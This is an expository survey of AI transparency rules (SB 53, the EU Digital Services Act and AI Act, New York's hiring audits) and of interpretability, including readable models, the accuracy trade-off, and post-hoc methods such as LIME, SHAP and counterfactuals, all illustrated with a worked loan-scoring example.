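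California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risk. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if they describe the kind of material removed and explain why. The state can enforce a company's published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

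Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), compiled with researchers at MIT and Princeton, scores developers on 100 indicators, which gives some idea of how much they would disclose if left to themselves. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (rounded to 41 on the website), according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Among the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release.

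The fall was probably less dramatic than it looks. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and made several stricter. It also added four low scorers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies averaged about 49. In addition, only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports on themselves, down from 74% in 2024. Such reports can raise a score considerably. The 2024 reports contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

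Still, some companies did get worse. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Mistral's fell by 37 points, though Mistral had stopped submitting its own report. Writer and IBM improved under the same stricter indicators. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives, which is a fair argument for making some disclosures compulsory.

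Publishing a model's weights did not guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek and Alibaba do so, yet scored only 32 and 26. Anyone can download and run their models while knowing little about the data used to train them.

### Rankings, researchers and auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that recommend posts or products to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their ranking and why some matter more than others. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change those parameters. If the example lender followed the same rule, it would have to name income, missed payments and years at the address, and say which counted most. It would not have to give the weights, so an applicant could not calculate a score from the disclosure.

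Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a recommendation feed that does not rely on profiling, pay for independent audits every year and give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks. A national regulator vets the researchers, and the platform can ask it to change a data request that threatens security or trade secrets. Researchers can also seek access to data that is already public on the platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers such access.

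Researchers with this kind of access can answer questions that they could not answer from documents alone. For example, they can use data on what a platform recommended to check whether the published parameters account for those recommendations. For AI built into these very large platforms, the European Parliament and Council have made the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for checks under the AI Act too.

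Authorities supervising high-risk systems under the AI Act can obtain the technical documentation and training data. They can demand source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Since the 2026 amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documents under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company where necessary. These bodies can still ask companies directly under any powers other laws give them.

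Nannini cites several legal scholars who warn that even strong transparency rights may achieve little if regulators lack the expertise to examine complex systems properly.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make audits public. Under its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.84. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

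In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5% in each case.

Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues named their paper after this ambiguity. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not cover them.

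The AI Act has a similar weakness, since a provider can conclude that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the provider must still register the system. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement in 2025, and Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council refused. Providers must name the exemption they rely on, though since the amendment they no longer have to summarise their reasons. Authorities can ask for the full assessment. The register gives outsiders a list of the companies that claim an exemption, which New York's investigators did not have.

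### Seeing a system and knowing it

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* suggests that better publication rules would not solve the whole problem. It lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal, and several apply directly to the instruments above. Disclosure achieves little if whoever receives it has no power to make the company change anything. A company can also release so much material that the important part is hard to find. And because systems change, a file that was accurate in March may be out of date by June.

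Their deeper objection is to the idea that people can learn the truth about a system by looking inside it. What the example lender does to applicants depends on the formula, but also on the clerk who types in the data, the manager who sets the threshold and whoever handles complaints. Someone who studied only the formula's three weights would learn nothing about these people. Ananny and Crawford therefore want critics to look across a system, at how its human and technical parts work together, and to hold the whole system to account.

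This argument is persuasive as a warning against relying on source code or model weights alone. It is weaker against the broader documents that the AI Act requires, which also cover data, testing and human oversight. It also does not explain what happened in New York, where investigators could find hardly any audits to interpret.

### Proving that a rule was followed

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues ask whether an organisation could keep its rule secret and still prove that it had followed the rule. One of their examples is the lottery for American immigrant visas, in which losing applicants cannot tell whether the draw was fair.

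Their solution uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before any applications arrive, the lender combines its weights and threshold with a long random number, runs them through a function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly recover the formula from the string, and the lender cannot later produce a different formula that matches it.

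The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof. When the lender refuses the applicant with an income of €3,000, one missed payment and one year at the address, it also supplies a mathematical proof that the committed formula gives a refusal for those facts. Software can check the proof without access to the weights or even the score, which was 4. If an employee had quietly subtracted 5 points for a missed payment instead of 3, the lender could not produce a valid proof for the resulting score. For a lottery, the organisation must also commit to its source of random numbers and combine it with a public random draw, so it cannot choose the winners.

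This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the organisation fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. The method could also expose the clerk's typing error, because the applicant would see that the proof was for one year at the address rather than four. It would not expose an error in a credit record that the applicant cannot check.

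The proof would be just as valid for a bad rule, such as one that awarded ten points for every year at an address and shut out almost every recent immigrant. The lender could also prove some properties of the rule, such as that nationality is not among the inputs, but years at an address may partly stand in for nationality. To prove the rule fair, someone would first have to state precisely what fairness requires, and a court or regulator might still need to open the envelope. Producing the proofs also takes far more computing than running the rule, which becomes a serious problem for a large neural network, though it hardly matters for three features.

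## Interpretable models and their accuracy

A lender can make its decisions easier to follow by choosing a model that people can read. Publishing a complex model, or proving that the lender applied it consistently, does not make the model easier to follow. The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate and so lead to worse decisions. This objection was fairly weak for ordinary tables of data, such as loan records, but it has become stronger since 2025.

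### Points, rules and trees

The example scorer is a point system, a short list of whole-number weights that a person can add up. Doctors have written hundreds of such systems by hand, but a program can also learn one from data. Rudin describes a learned system that estimates whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It adds points for earlier arrests and for being aged 18 to 24, and subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%.

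To learn a short model, the program looks for the smallest value of

> share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × size of the model

Size means the number of features in a point system, or the number of rules in a list. λ (lambda) is the penalty for each additional feature or rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra feature has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

The search is hard because the weights must be whole numbers. If each weight can range from −10 to 10, three features allow 9,261 combinations, and 100 features allow about 10¹³². Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is quicker but tends to make it less accurate. Newer programs can discard most combinations without trying them, and Rudin reports that they find the best or nearly the best system within minutes for a moderate number of features.

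A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the lender checks in order, and the first one that fits decides the case. A simple list might be "if the applicant has missed more than two payments, refuse; otherwise, if monthly income is below €1,500, refuse; otherwise, approve."

A decision tree instead asks a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. A shallow tree might first ask whether a person has missed any payments, then ask about their income if they haven't and their years at the address if they have, so that every case is decided after two questions. Older programs build trees greedily, picking the best next question and never reconsidering it. Rudin warns that this can produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Searching for the best small tree avoids this but takes longer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested 16 interpretable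 methods on 216 datasets, found that the methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model keeps the adding-up of a point system but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

> g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

For a loan, E[y] is the predicted probability of repayment. Each xⱼ is a feature, and fⱼ is the curve that turns its value into points. The starting value b is the same for everyone. The function g converts the probability into points, usually by taking the logarithm of the odds.

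Suppose b is 1. For the refused applicant, the income of €3,000 adds 0.8, the missed payment subtracts 1.2 and the single year at the address subtracts 0.2. The total is 0.4, which converts to a 60% chance of repayment. If the curve for missed payments adds 0.3 for people who have none, the same applicant without the missed payment would have a total of 1.9, or an 87% chance of repayment.

Each curve shows how many points a feature adds or subtracts at each value along the horizontal axis. The curve for years at an address might climb steeply for three years and then level off, so a second year would add points but a twelfth would not. The example scorer is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines, so the twelfth year adds as many points as the second.

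The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine. It builds each curve from many small decision trees that each use only that curve's feature. It can also include terms for pairs of features, as the 5,050-weight model does, but only a few.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* notes that additive models are highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and that they are harder to read when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the lender predicts whether a borrower will pay on time, pay late or never pay. Each outcome then has its own curves. A rising curve for "on time" does not necessarily mean that paying on time becomes more likely, because the curve for "late" may rise faster.

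### The trade-off argument

Opponents of requiring interpretable models argue that the most accurate models are opaque and that their advantage in accuracy is large enough to matter. They also assume that a model that predicts past records more accurately will lead to better decisions. If all three claims are true, a lender or hospital that insists on an interpretable model will make worse decisions.

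Rudin calls the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart had no units and was not based on data. She limits her claim to data with meaningful features, such as income or age, where she says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

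Her best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true positive and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

This is good evidence that courts do not need a secret commercial tool to get predictions of that quality. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because COMPAS was designed by experts rather than learned from data. Rudin says its documentation suggests that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it.

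In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted default as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and a team that submitted an interpretable additive model won a prize.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many different models usually perform about as well as the best one, and researchers call this group the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this argument from probability as a theory. A lender still has to search for a simple model and may not find one.

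### What the benchmarks show

Older comparisons mostly support Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician Hand's finding that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, and concluded after 68,500 runs that there was "no strict trade-off". This means that interpretable models are not always less accurate, though they may still often be.

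A larger benchmark, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), found that they did. It used 51 datasets chosen from more than 1,000 and tuned most methods extensively. Rudin had complained that researchers often exaggerate differences by tuning rival methods badly. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results for the explainable boosting machine, because its developers helped choose the settings and some of its runs were allowed to exceed the time limit.

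The benchmark rates methods with the Elo system used for chess players, in which a method with a 400-point lead over another has expected odds of 10 to 1 of doing better on a dataset. It also measures how much lower the best method's error is than the rated method's, averaged across datasets. The table gives results from late 2026, as reported in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Interpretable? | Rating | How much lower the best method's error is |
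|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, a large set of decision trees | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Mostly | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | If it has few features | 988 | 33.8% |

The last three rows of the table show tuned versions that combine several models of the same kind, so even the explainable boosting machine is harder to interpret than a single additive model.

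The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy looked small for so long because the additive model is not much less accurate than large sets of decision trees such as LightGBM, which were the standard choice for tabular data. The ratings imply that LightGBM would do better than the additive model on about 71% of datasets, but usually not by much. Kumo-Tabular would do better than the additive model on about 98%.

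Foundation models for tables are the main reason the gap has widened. In mid-2025, the best method's error was on average 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's, and it is now 20.6% lower. Developers train foundation models on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. The lender then supplies its past loan records along with the new applicant's details, and the model makes a prediction without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one such model with 220 million parameters. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* says that, as late as December 2025, the sensible advice would have been to use foundation models only for very small datasets.

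The lead may be smaller in lending. TabArena splits each dataset at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases, but a lender has to use the records of earlier borrowers to predict how next year's will behave. Prior Labs, which sells foundation models, reports that tuned neural networks still beat its main model on data split by date, on very large datasets, and on groups absent from training, such as patients at a new hospital. This doesn't support interpretable models, however, because those neural networks are opaque too.

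So the first premise is now true of tabular data on average, though not of every dataset. A lender cannot tell from an average whether an additive model would do worse on its own records. TabArena includes several credit datasets, but also datasets on concrete and superconductors. The lender has to try several interpretable models, because there is no reliable way to choose the best one in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found a clear ranking of models when the task was to predict a quantity, but none when it was to sort cases into two classes, such as "will repay" and "will default".

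### Images and text

The first premise is much harder to dispute for images and text. A single pixel or word means little, so a short formula has nothing useful to add up. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in image recognition, but argues that engineers can build some interpretability into them. Her example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. They show which parts they matched, but they still learn their own measure of similarity, which no one can check by hand.

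In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that, for text, the choice Rudin offers is no longer available in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract facts from documents and leaving the reasoning to a readable probabilistic model designed by experts. A lender could use a language model to read bank statements and the three-feature scorer to decide. The applicant could check the scorer's arithmetic, but would also need to see the extracted facts, because the language model might misread a late payment as a missed one. Leonelli calls this translation from text to facts the least certain part of the design.

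### Does the difference matter?

For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures error by how often a model ranks a pair of cases the wrong way round. Suppose the lender's additive model gives a borrower who repays a higher score than one who defaults in 80% of such pairs, so its error is 20%. Cutting that error by the average of 20.6% would raise the share of pairs ranked correctly to about 84%. A large bank might save a lot of money, and some sound borrowers would get loans they would otherwise be refused. If the additive model already ranked 98% of pairs correctly, the same relative improvement would add less than half a percentage point.

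Better data can improve accuracy more than a better algorithm. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret its results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. Correcting them improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were small and readable.

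Rudin has proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, predicts that black boxes would then rarely or never be used for such decisions. That now seems doubtful, because a company with a foundation model could often show that it is more accurate than the interpretable alternatives. The milder rule would make companies report how accurate those alternatives are. It would be useful even where the black box is more accurate, because a regulator could see how much accuracy would be lost by switching to an interpretable model.

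A company also can't always make up for opacity by attaching explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that several popular kinds of explanation for single decisions give no information about how a model treats other cases unless the model is already known to be suitably simple or smooth.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

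A well-known medical case suggests that predicting past records more accurately does not always lead to better decisions. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model, a neural network, scored 0.86 on the pairwise measure described above, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. But another model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

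*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) retells the story of a misleading pattern in the records of pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used predictions based on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it might have learned this pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed.

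Caruana and colleagues then trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the mistake was visible in a separate term of the model, which doctors could delete or correct. Interpretability did not reduce accuracy in this case. The additive model with pair terms scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees.

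Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma rule made those predictions more accurate. Similarly, if a bank had always required a guarantor from applicants with missed payments, those applicants' loans might look unusually safe. A model trained on the bank's records could then recommend approving such applicants without a guarantor.

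To find these mistakes in an interpretable model, someone has to look at the curve and know that asthma is dangerous for a pneumonia patient. That person could still miss a harmful pattern that seems plausible.

### London's defence of tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that, in medicine, showing that a system works can matter more than explaining how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Other treatments had convincing theories behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. If medical explanations are often incomplete or wrong, demanding one from a diagnostic system could deprive patients of a more accurate tool for little benefit.

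London's argument is a strong one against treating explanation as a substitute for testing, but its comparison with drugs sets a high standard. A clinical trial gives the drug to some patients and not to others, then compares their outcomes. Most predictive models are tested only on old records, a test the asthma rule would have passed. The argument therefore supports an opaque model that has improved patients' outcomes in a proper trial, but gives much less support to one that has only scored well on a benchmark.

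Even a good trial covers only the conditions in which it took place. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which described the type of machine and not the patient. Such a system could be much less accurate at a hospital with different equipment. Doctors who know what a model relies on are more likely to predict where it will fail.

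The argument also does not apply well to lending. Patients and their doctors usually both want an accurate diagnosis, but a refused loan applicant may want to dispute the bank's decision. Knowing that the bank's model is right 90% of the time does not help the applicant do that.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The Rashomon set has a less welcome consequence for the people a model judges. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still reach opposite decisions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender considers a second rule:

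> Score = 3 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments
>
> Approve at 6 or more.

The applicant who earns €3,000 and has missed one payment scored 4 under the original rule, and the lender refused the loan. Under this rule the score is 9 − 3 = 6, and the lender approves it. For someone who earns €1,500, has never missed a payment and has lived at the same address for five years, the score would fall from 8 to 4.5, and the lender would refuse a loan it would have approved under the original rule.

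Suppose two rules are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 past borrowers, and both are wrong about the same 60. Each rule is then wrong about 40 borrowers that the other gets right, so the two give different predictions for 80 people even though both are 90% accurate.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured how much predictions can differ between models of similar accuracy in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). In the Florida data on COMPAS, they found that switching from the best model to one 1% less accurate could change the prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model was chosen from all those within 1% of the best model's accuracy.

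Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that is easiest to understand, or add requirements of their own, without losing accuracy. The lender in the example could choose the second rule because it is shorter and does not penalise people for having moved recently. The variety is more troubling for the applicant. The refusal depended on a choice between models that were about equally accurate, which may be a reason to challenge it.

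An interpretable model does not solve this. The original scorer's formula shows exactly how the applicant got 4 points, but it does not show that an equally accurate rule would have approved the loan.

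## How explanations are computed after the fact

Most post-hoc explanation methods work by experiment. A program feeds the model invented applicants, records their scores and summarises how the scores vary. Because the program never reads the model's weights, it works on both a neural network and the three-feature scorer.

The scorer can be understood without after-the-fact explanation methods, which makes it a useful test of them. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) argue in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that there is little reason to trust a method on a deep neural network if it fails on a simple linear model. The three best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, all give correct results for the applicant who earns €3,000 a month, has missed one payment, has lived at the same address for one year, and scores 4 when approval requires 6. But they disagree on which feature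 matters most.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply around a single case, much as a curved road looks straight over a few metres.

The program creates variants of the applicant by changing some of the features, and runs the model on each variant. It gives close variants more weight than distant ones, then fits a simple formula to the weighted results. The numbers in that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

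> Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the lender's model, x is the applicant and z is a variant. Ω is a penalty for making g complicated, for example by using too many features. D is the distance between the variant and the applicant, and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. If σ is 1, a variant at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2 has 0.02.

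The applicant and three variants are enough to recover the scorer's weights. The applicant scores 4. With €1,000 more income the score is 6, with no missed payment it is 7, and with one more year at the address it is 5. The only linear formula that fits all four results has the weights 2, −3 and 1, the same as the scorer's. Adding more variants cannot change the formula, however heavily they are weighted, because it already fits them perfectly.

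Missed payments therefore have the largest weight, but only because of the units. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands of euros, income would have a weight of 20.

The width of the neighbourhood matters when the model is not linear. Suppose a missed payment lowers the score by 3 points during the first ten years at an address and by 1 point after that. A narrow neighbourhood around the applicant gives −3, while one wide enough to include people with twenty years at their address gives something between −3 and −1. According to *Green LIME* (2025), the right width is still disputed. A strongly curved model needs a narrow neighbourhood, but someone who doesn't know the model's shape cannot tell how narrow. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), notes that LIME's results can also change from one run to the next because the variants are random.

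The standard LIME software for tables would return numbers other than 2, −3 and 1, because it first sorts each feature into four ranges and then estimates the effect of being in the applicant's range rather than the others. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the result is the feature's weight times the average gap between the applicant's range and the other three. Suppose the variants in the four income ranges have average incomes of 2, 3, 4 and 5 thousand euros, and the applicant is in the second range. The gaps are 1, −1 and −2, with an average of −0.67, so LIME returns 2 × −0.67 = −1.33 for income. The sign has changed because the number now compares the applicant's income range with the others. More income still raises the score, but this applicant's income is lower than most.

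For text, LIME deletes words instead of changing numbers, and for images it greys out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

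### SHAP: the difference from other applicants

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It adapts a formula that the game theorist Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose the lender's applicants earn €3,500 a month on average, have missed 0.5 payments and have lived at their address for 4 years. Their average score is 7 − 1.5 + 4 = 9.5. SHAP starts from that average and reveals the applicant's features one at a time:

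- An income of €3,000 takes the score from 9.5 to 8.5, so income gets −1.
- One missed payment takes it from 8.5 to 7, so missed payments get −1.5.
- One year at the address takes it from 7 to 4, so years at the address get −3.

The three attributions add up to −5.5, which is exactly 4 minus 9.5. The short time at the address now counts most.

The order makes no difference here, because the scorer only adds up separate contributions. For any such model, with features treated as independent, each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In other models the order can matter. Suppose the lender adds a 2-point bonus for people who have both a clean record and four years at their address, and SHAP compares someone who has both with someone who has neither. Whichever feature is added second triggers the bonus. SHAP averages over all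 possible orders, so each feature gets 1 of the 2 points.

The general formula for a feature i is

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other features, and n is the total number of features. v(S) is the average score when the program fixes the features in S at the applicant's values and lets the rest vary. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before feature i. With three features there are six orders. Income comes first in two of them, so its effect when no other feature is fixed has a weight of one third.

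Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the whole gap between the model's prediction and the baseline prediction, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more whatever the other features are, that feature's attribution must not fall.

With 100 features there are more than 10³⁰ groups, so SHAP programs usually work from a sample of them. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does, but uses weights that make the formula's coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

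The proof that SHAP is unique can give a false sense of certainty because it takes v as given, and v depends on whom someone chooses to compare the applicant with. If the lender compares the applicant only with approved newcomers, who earn €4,000 on average, have missed no payments and have lived at their address for one year, the attributions become −2 for income, −3 for the missed payment and 0 for the address. If it uses an imaginary person with zeros for everything, they become 6, −3 and 1, the applicant's points under the formula.

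Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed the same effect in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan company. The model rejected a high-income applicant with a default score of 0.28. In a comparison with all applicants, the person's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio seemed to play no part. In a comparison with accepted applicants, these features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 to the score. Merrick and Taly recommend that whoever wants the explanation choose the comparison group deliberately, rather than leave it to the software's settings. That seems right for a refused applicant, who probably wants to know what set them apart from people who got the loan.

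To save time, programs often replace the full list of past applicants used for comparison with a few typical ones. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this changes the quantity SHAP estimates, not only the precision of the estimate. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of SHAP on credit, fraud and other data. The version that used zeros for comparison ranked features differently from those that used real records.

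### Counterfactuals: the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant which different facts would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed computing it by looking for the smallest change that reaches the desired score. Their program looks for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

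> λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the target score y′, and the second is the distance from the real applicant. The program repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The refused applicant needs 2 more points. An income of €4,000 or three years at the address would bring the score to 6, and having no missed payment would bring it to 7. Any one of these changes would reverse the refusal, and nothing in the scorer's formula makes one of them "the" explanation. The program's choice depends on how it measures distance.

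Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread among applicants:

> d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) for income is the median of the distances between each applicant's income and the median income. This example assumes a MAD of €1,000 for income, 0.5 for missed payments and 2.5 for years at the address. The table compares the measure based on MAD with two cruder ones that simply add up the changes.

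| Change | Distance with income in thousands of euros | Distance with income in euros | Distance divided by typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from €3,000 to €4,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Years at the address from 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |

Income and the missed payment tie under the first measure, the missed payment comes first under the second, and the address comes first under the third. The third result also depends on the other applicants. In a town where people rarely move and the typical spread is one year, two more years at the same address would be a distance of 2, and income would come first instead.

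All three measures favour changing only one feature. Squaring the changes before adding them spreads them across several features. With income measured in thousands of euros, the nearest approved application would then have €286 more income, seven more weeks at the address and 0.43 fewer missed payments, which is impossible because missed payments are whole numbers.

Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. When they used squared distances, the counterfactuals included fractional and negative values for race. Restricting race to its two recorded values produced impossible grade averages instead, including 8.4 and −1.6. When they weighted distances by median absolute deviation (MAD), the counterfactuals changed the exam score but not the grade averages, and for Black students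 they also changed race to white. This showed that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

The lender also has to decide which features the program may change. An applicant cannot undo a missed payment, although the lender can correct one that it recorded by mistake. If missed payments are excluded, the program can still change income and years at the address, but an applicant who needs the money this year can act only on income. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals, and later programs such as DiCE search for a varied set of them.

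### Three correct answers

LIME picks out the missed payment, SHAP picks out the short time at the address, and a counterfactual search can pick any of the three features. The results differ, even though the scorer's workings are fully visible and every calculation is correct, because the methods compute different things. LIME measures how strongly the score responds to each feature, SHAP measures how each feature separates the applicant from other people, and a counterfactual search finds a change that would have led to approval.

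One missed payment lowers the score three times as much as one year at the address raises it, so LIME ranks missed payments first. But the applicant has missed only half a payment more than average and has lived at the address for three years less than average, so SHAP ranks time at the address first.

LIME and SHAP do not use the approval threshold when they explain the score. If the lender raised the threshold from 6 to 7, their explanations would stay the same, but the applicant would need an income of €4,500 instead of €4,000. This makes SHAP a poor guide to what the applicant should do. It attributes −1 to income, which may look minor, but a higher income alone could have secured the loan. Raising it to the average of €3,500 would not be enough, because the score would only be 5.

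Two methods can disagree about a neural network without either being wrong. This lets a lender pick the explanation that suits it, as Busuioc and colleagues warn, without telling the applicant anything false. An applicant who receives a list of the most important features needs to know what "important" means and whom the lender used for comparison.

### Anchors and gradients

An anchor is a rule that is enough on its own to make the model's decision almost certain. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed the method in *Anchors* because people often cannot tell which other cases a LIME explanation applies to. For the refused applicant, one anchor is "income of €3,000 or less, at least one missed payment and less than three years at the address", because everyone who fits this description scores below 6.

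One method explains a model's decision with a rule. It starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, testing each candidate on invented cases. It accepts a rule if the model gives the same decision in a large enough share of the invented cases that fit it, 95% in the original experiments. Among the acceptable rules, it prefers those that cover the most cases. If a rule explaining a loan refusal includes a condition on income, removing that condition would make the rule cover more people, but some high earners who fit the shorter rule would get the loan. For a model of Lending Club loans, the method found that a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan.

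A gradient explanation measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly. For the scorer, the gradient is 2, −3 and 1 for every applicant, the same as LIME's result. Engineers mostly use gradients with neural networks, where software can calculate them from the network's internals. For an image, they can colour each pixel by the size of its gradient to make a saliency map, which shows the areas that affect the output most. Gradients are useless for an ordinary decision tree, because its output stays the same until an input crosses a boundary and then jumps.

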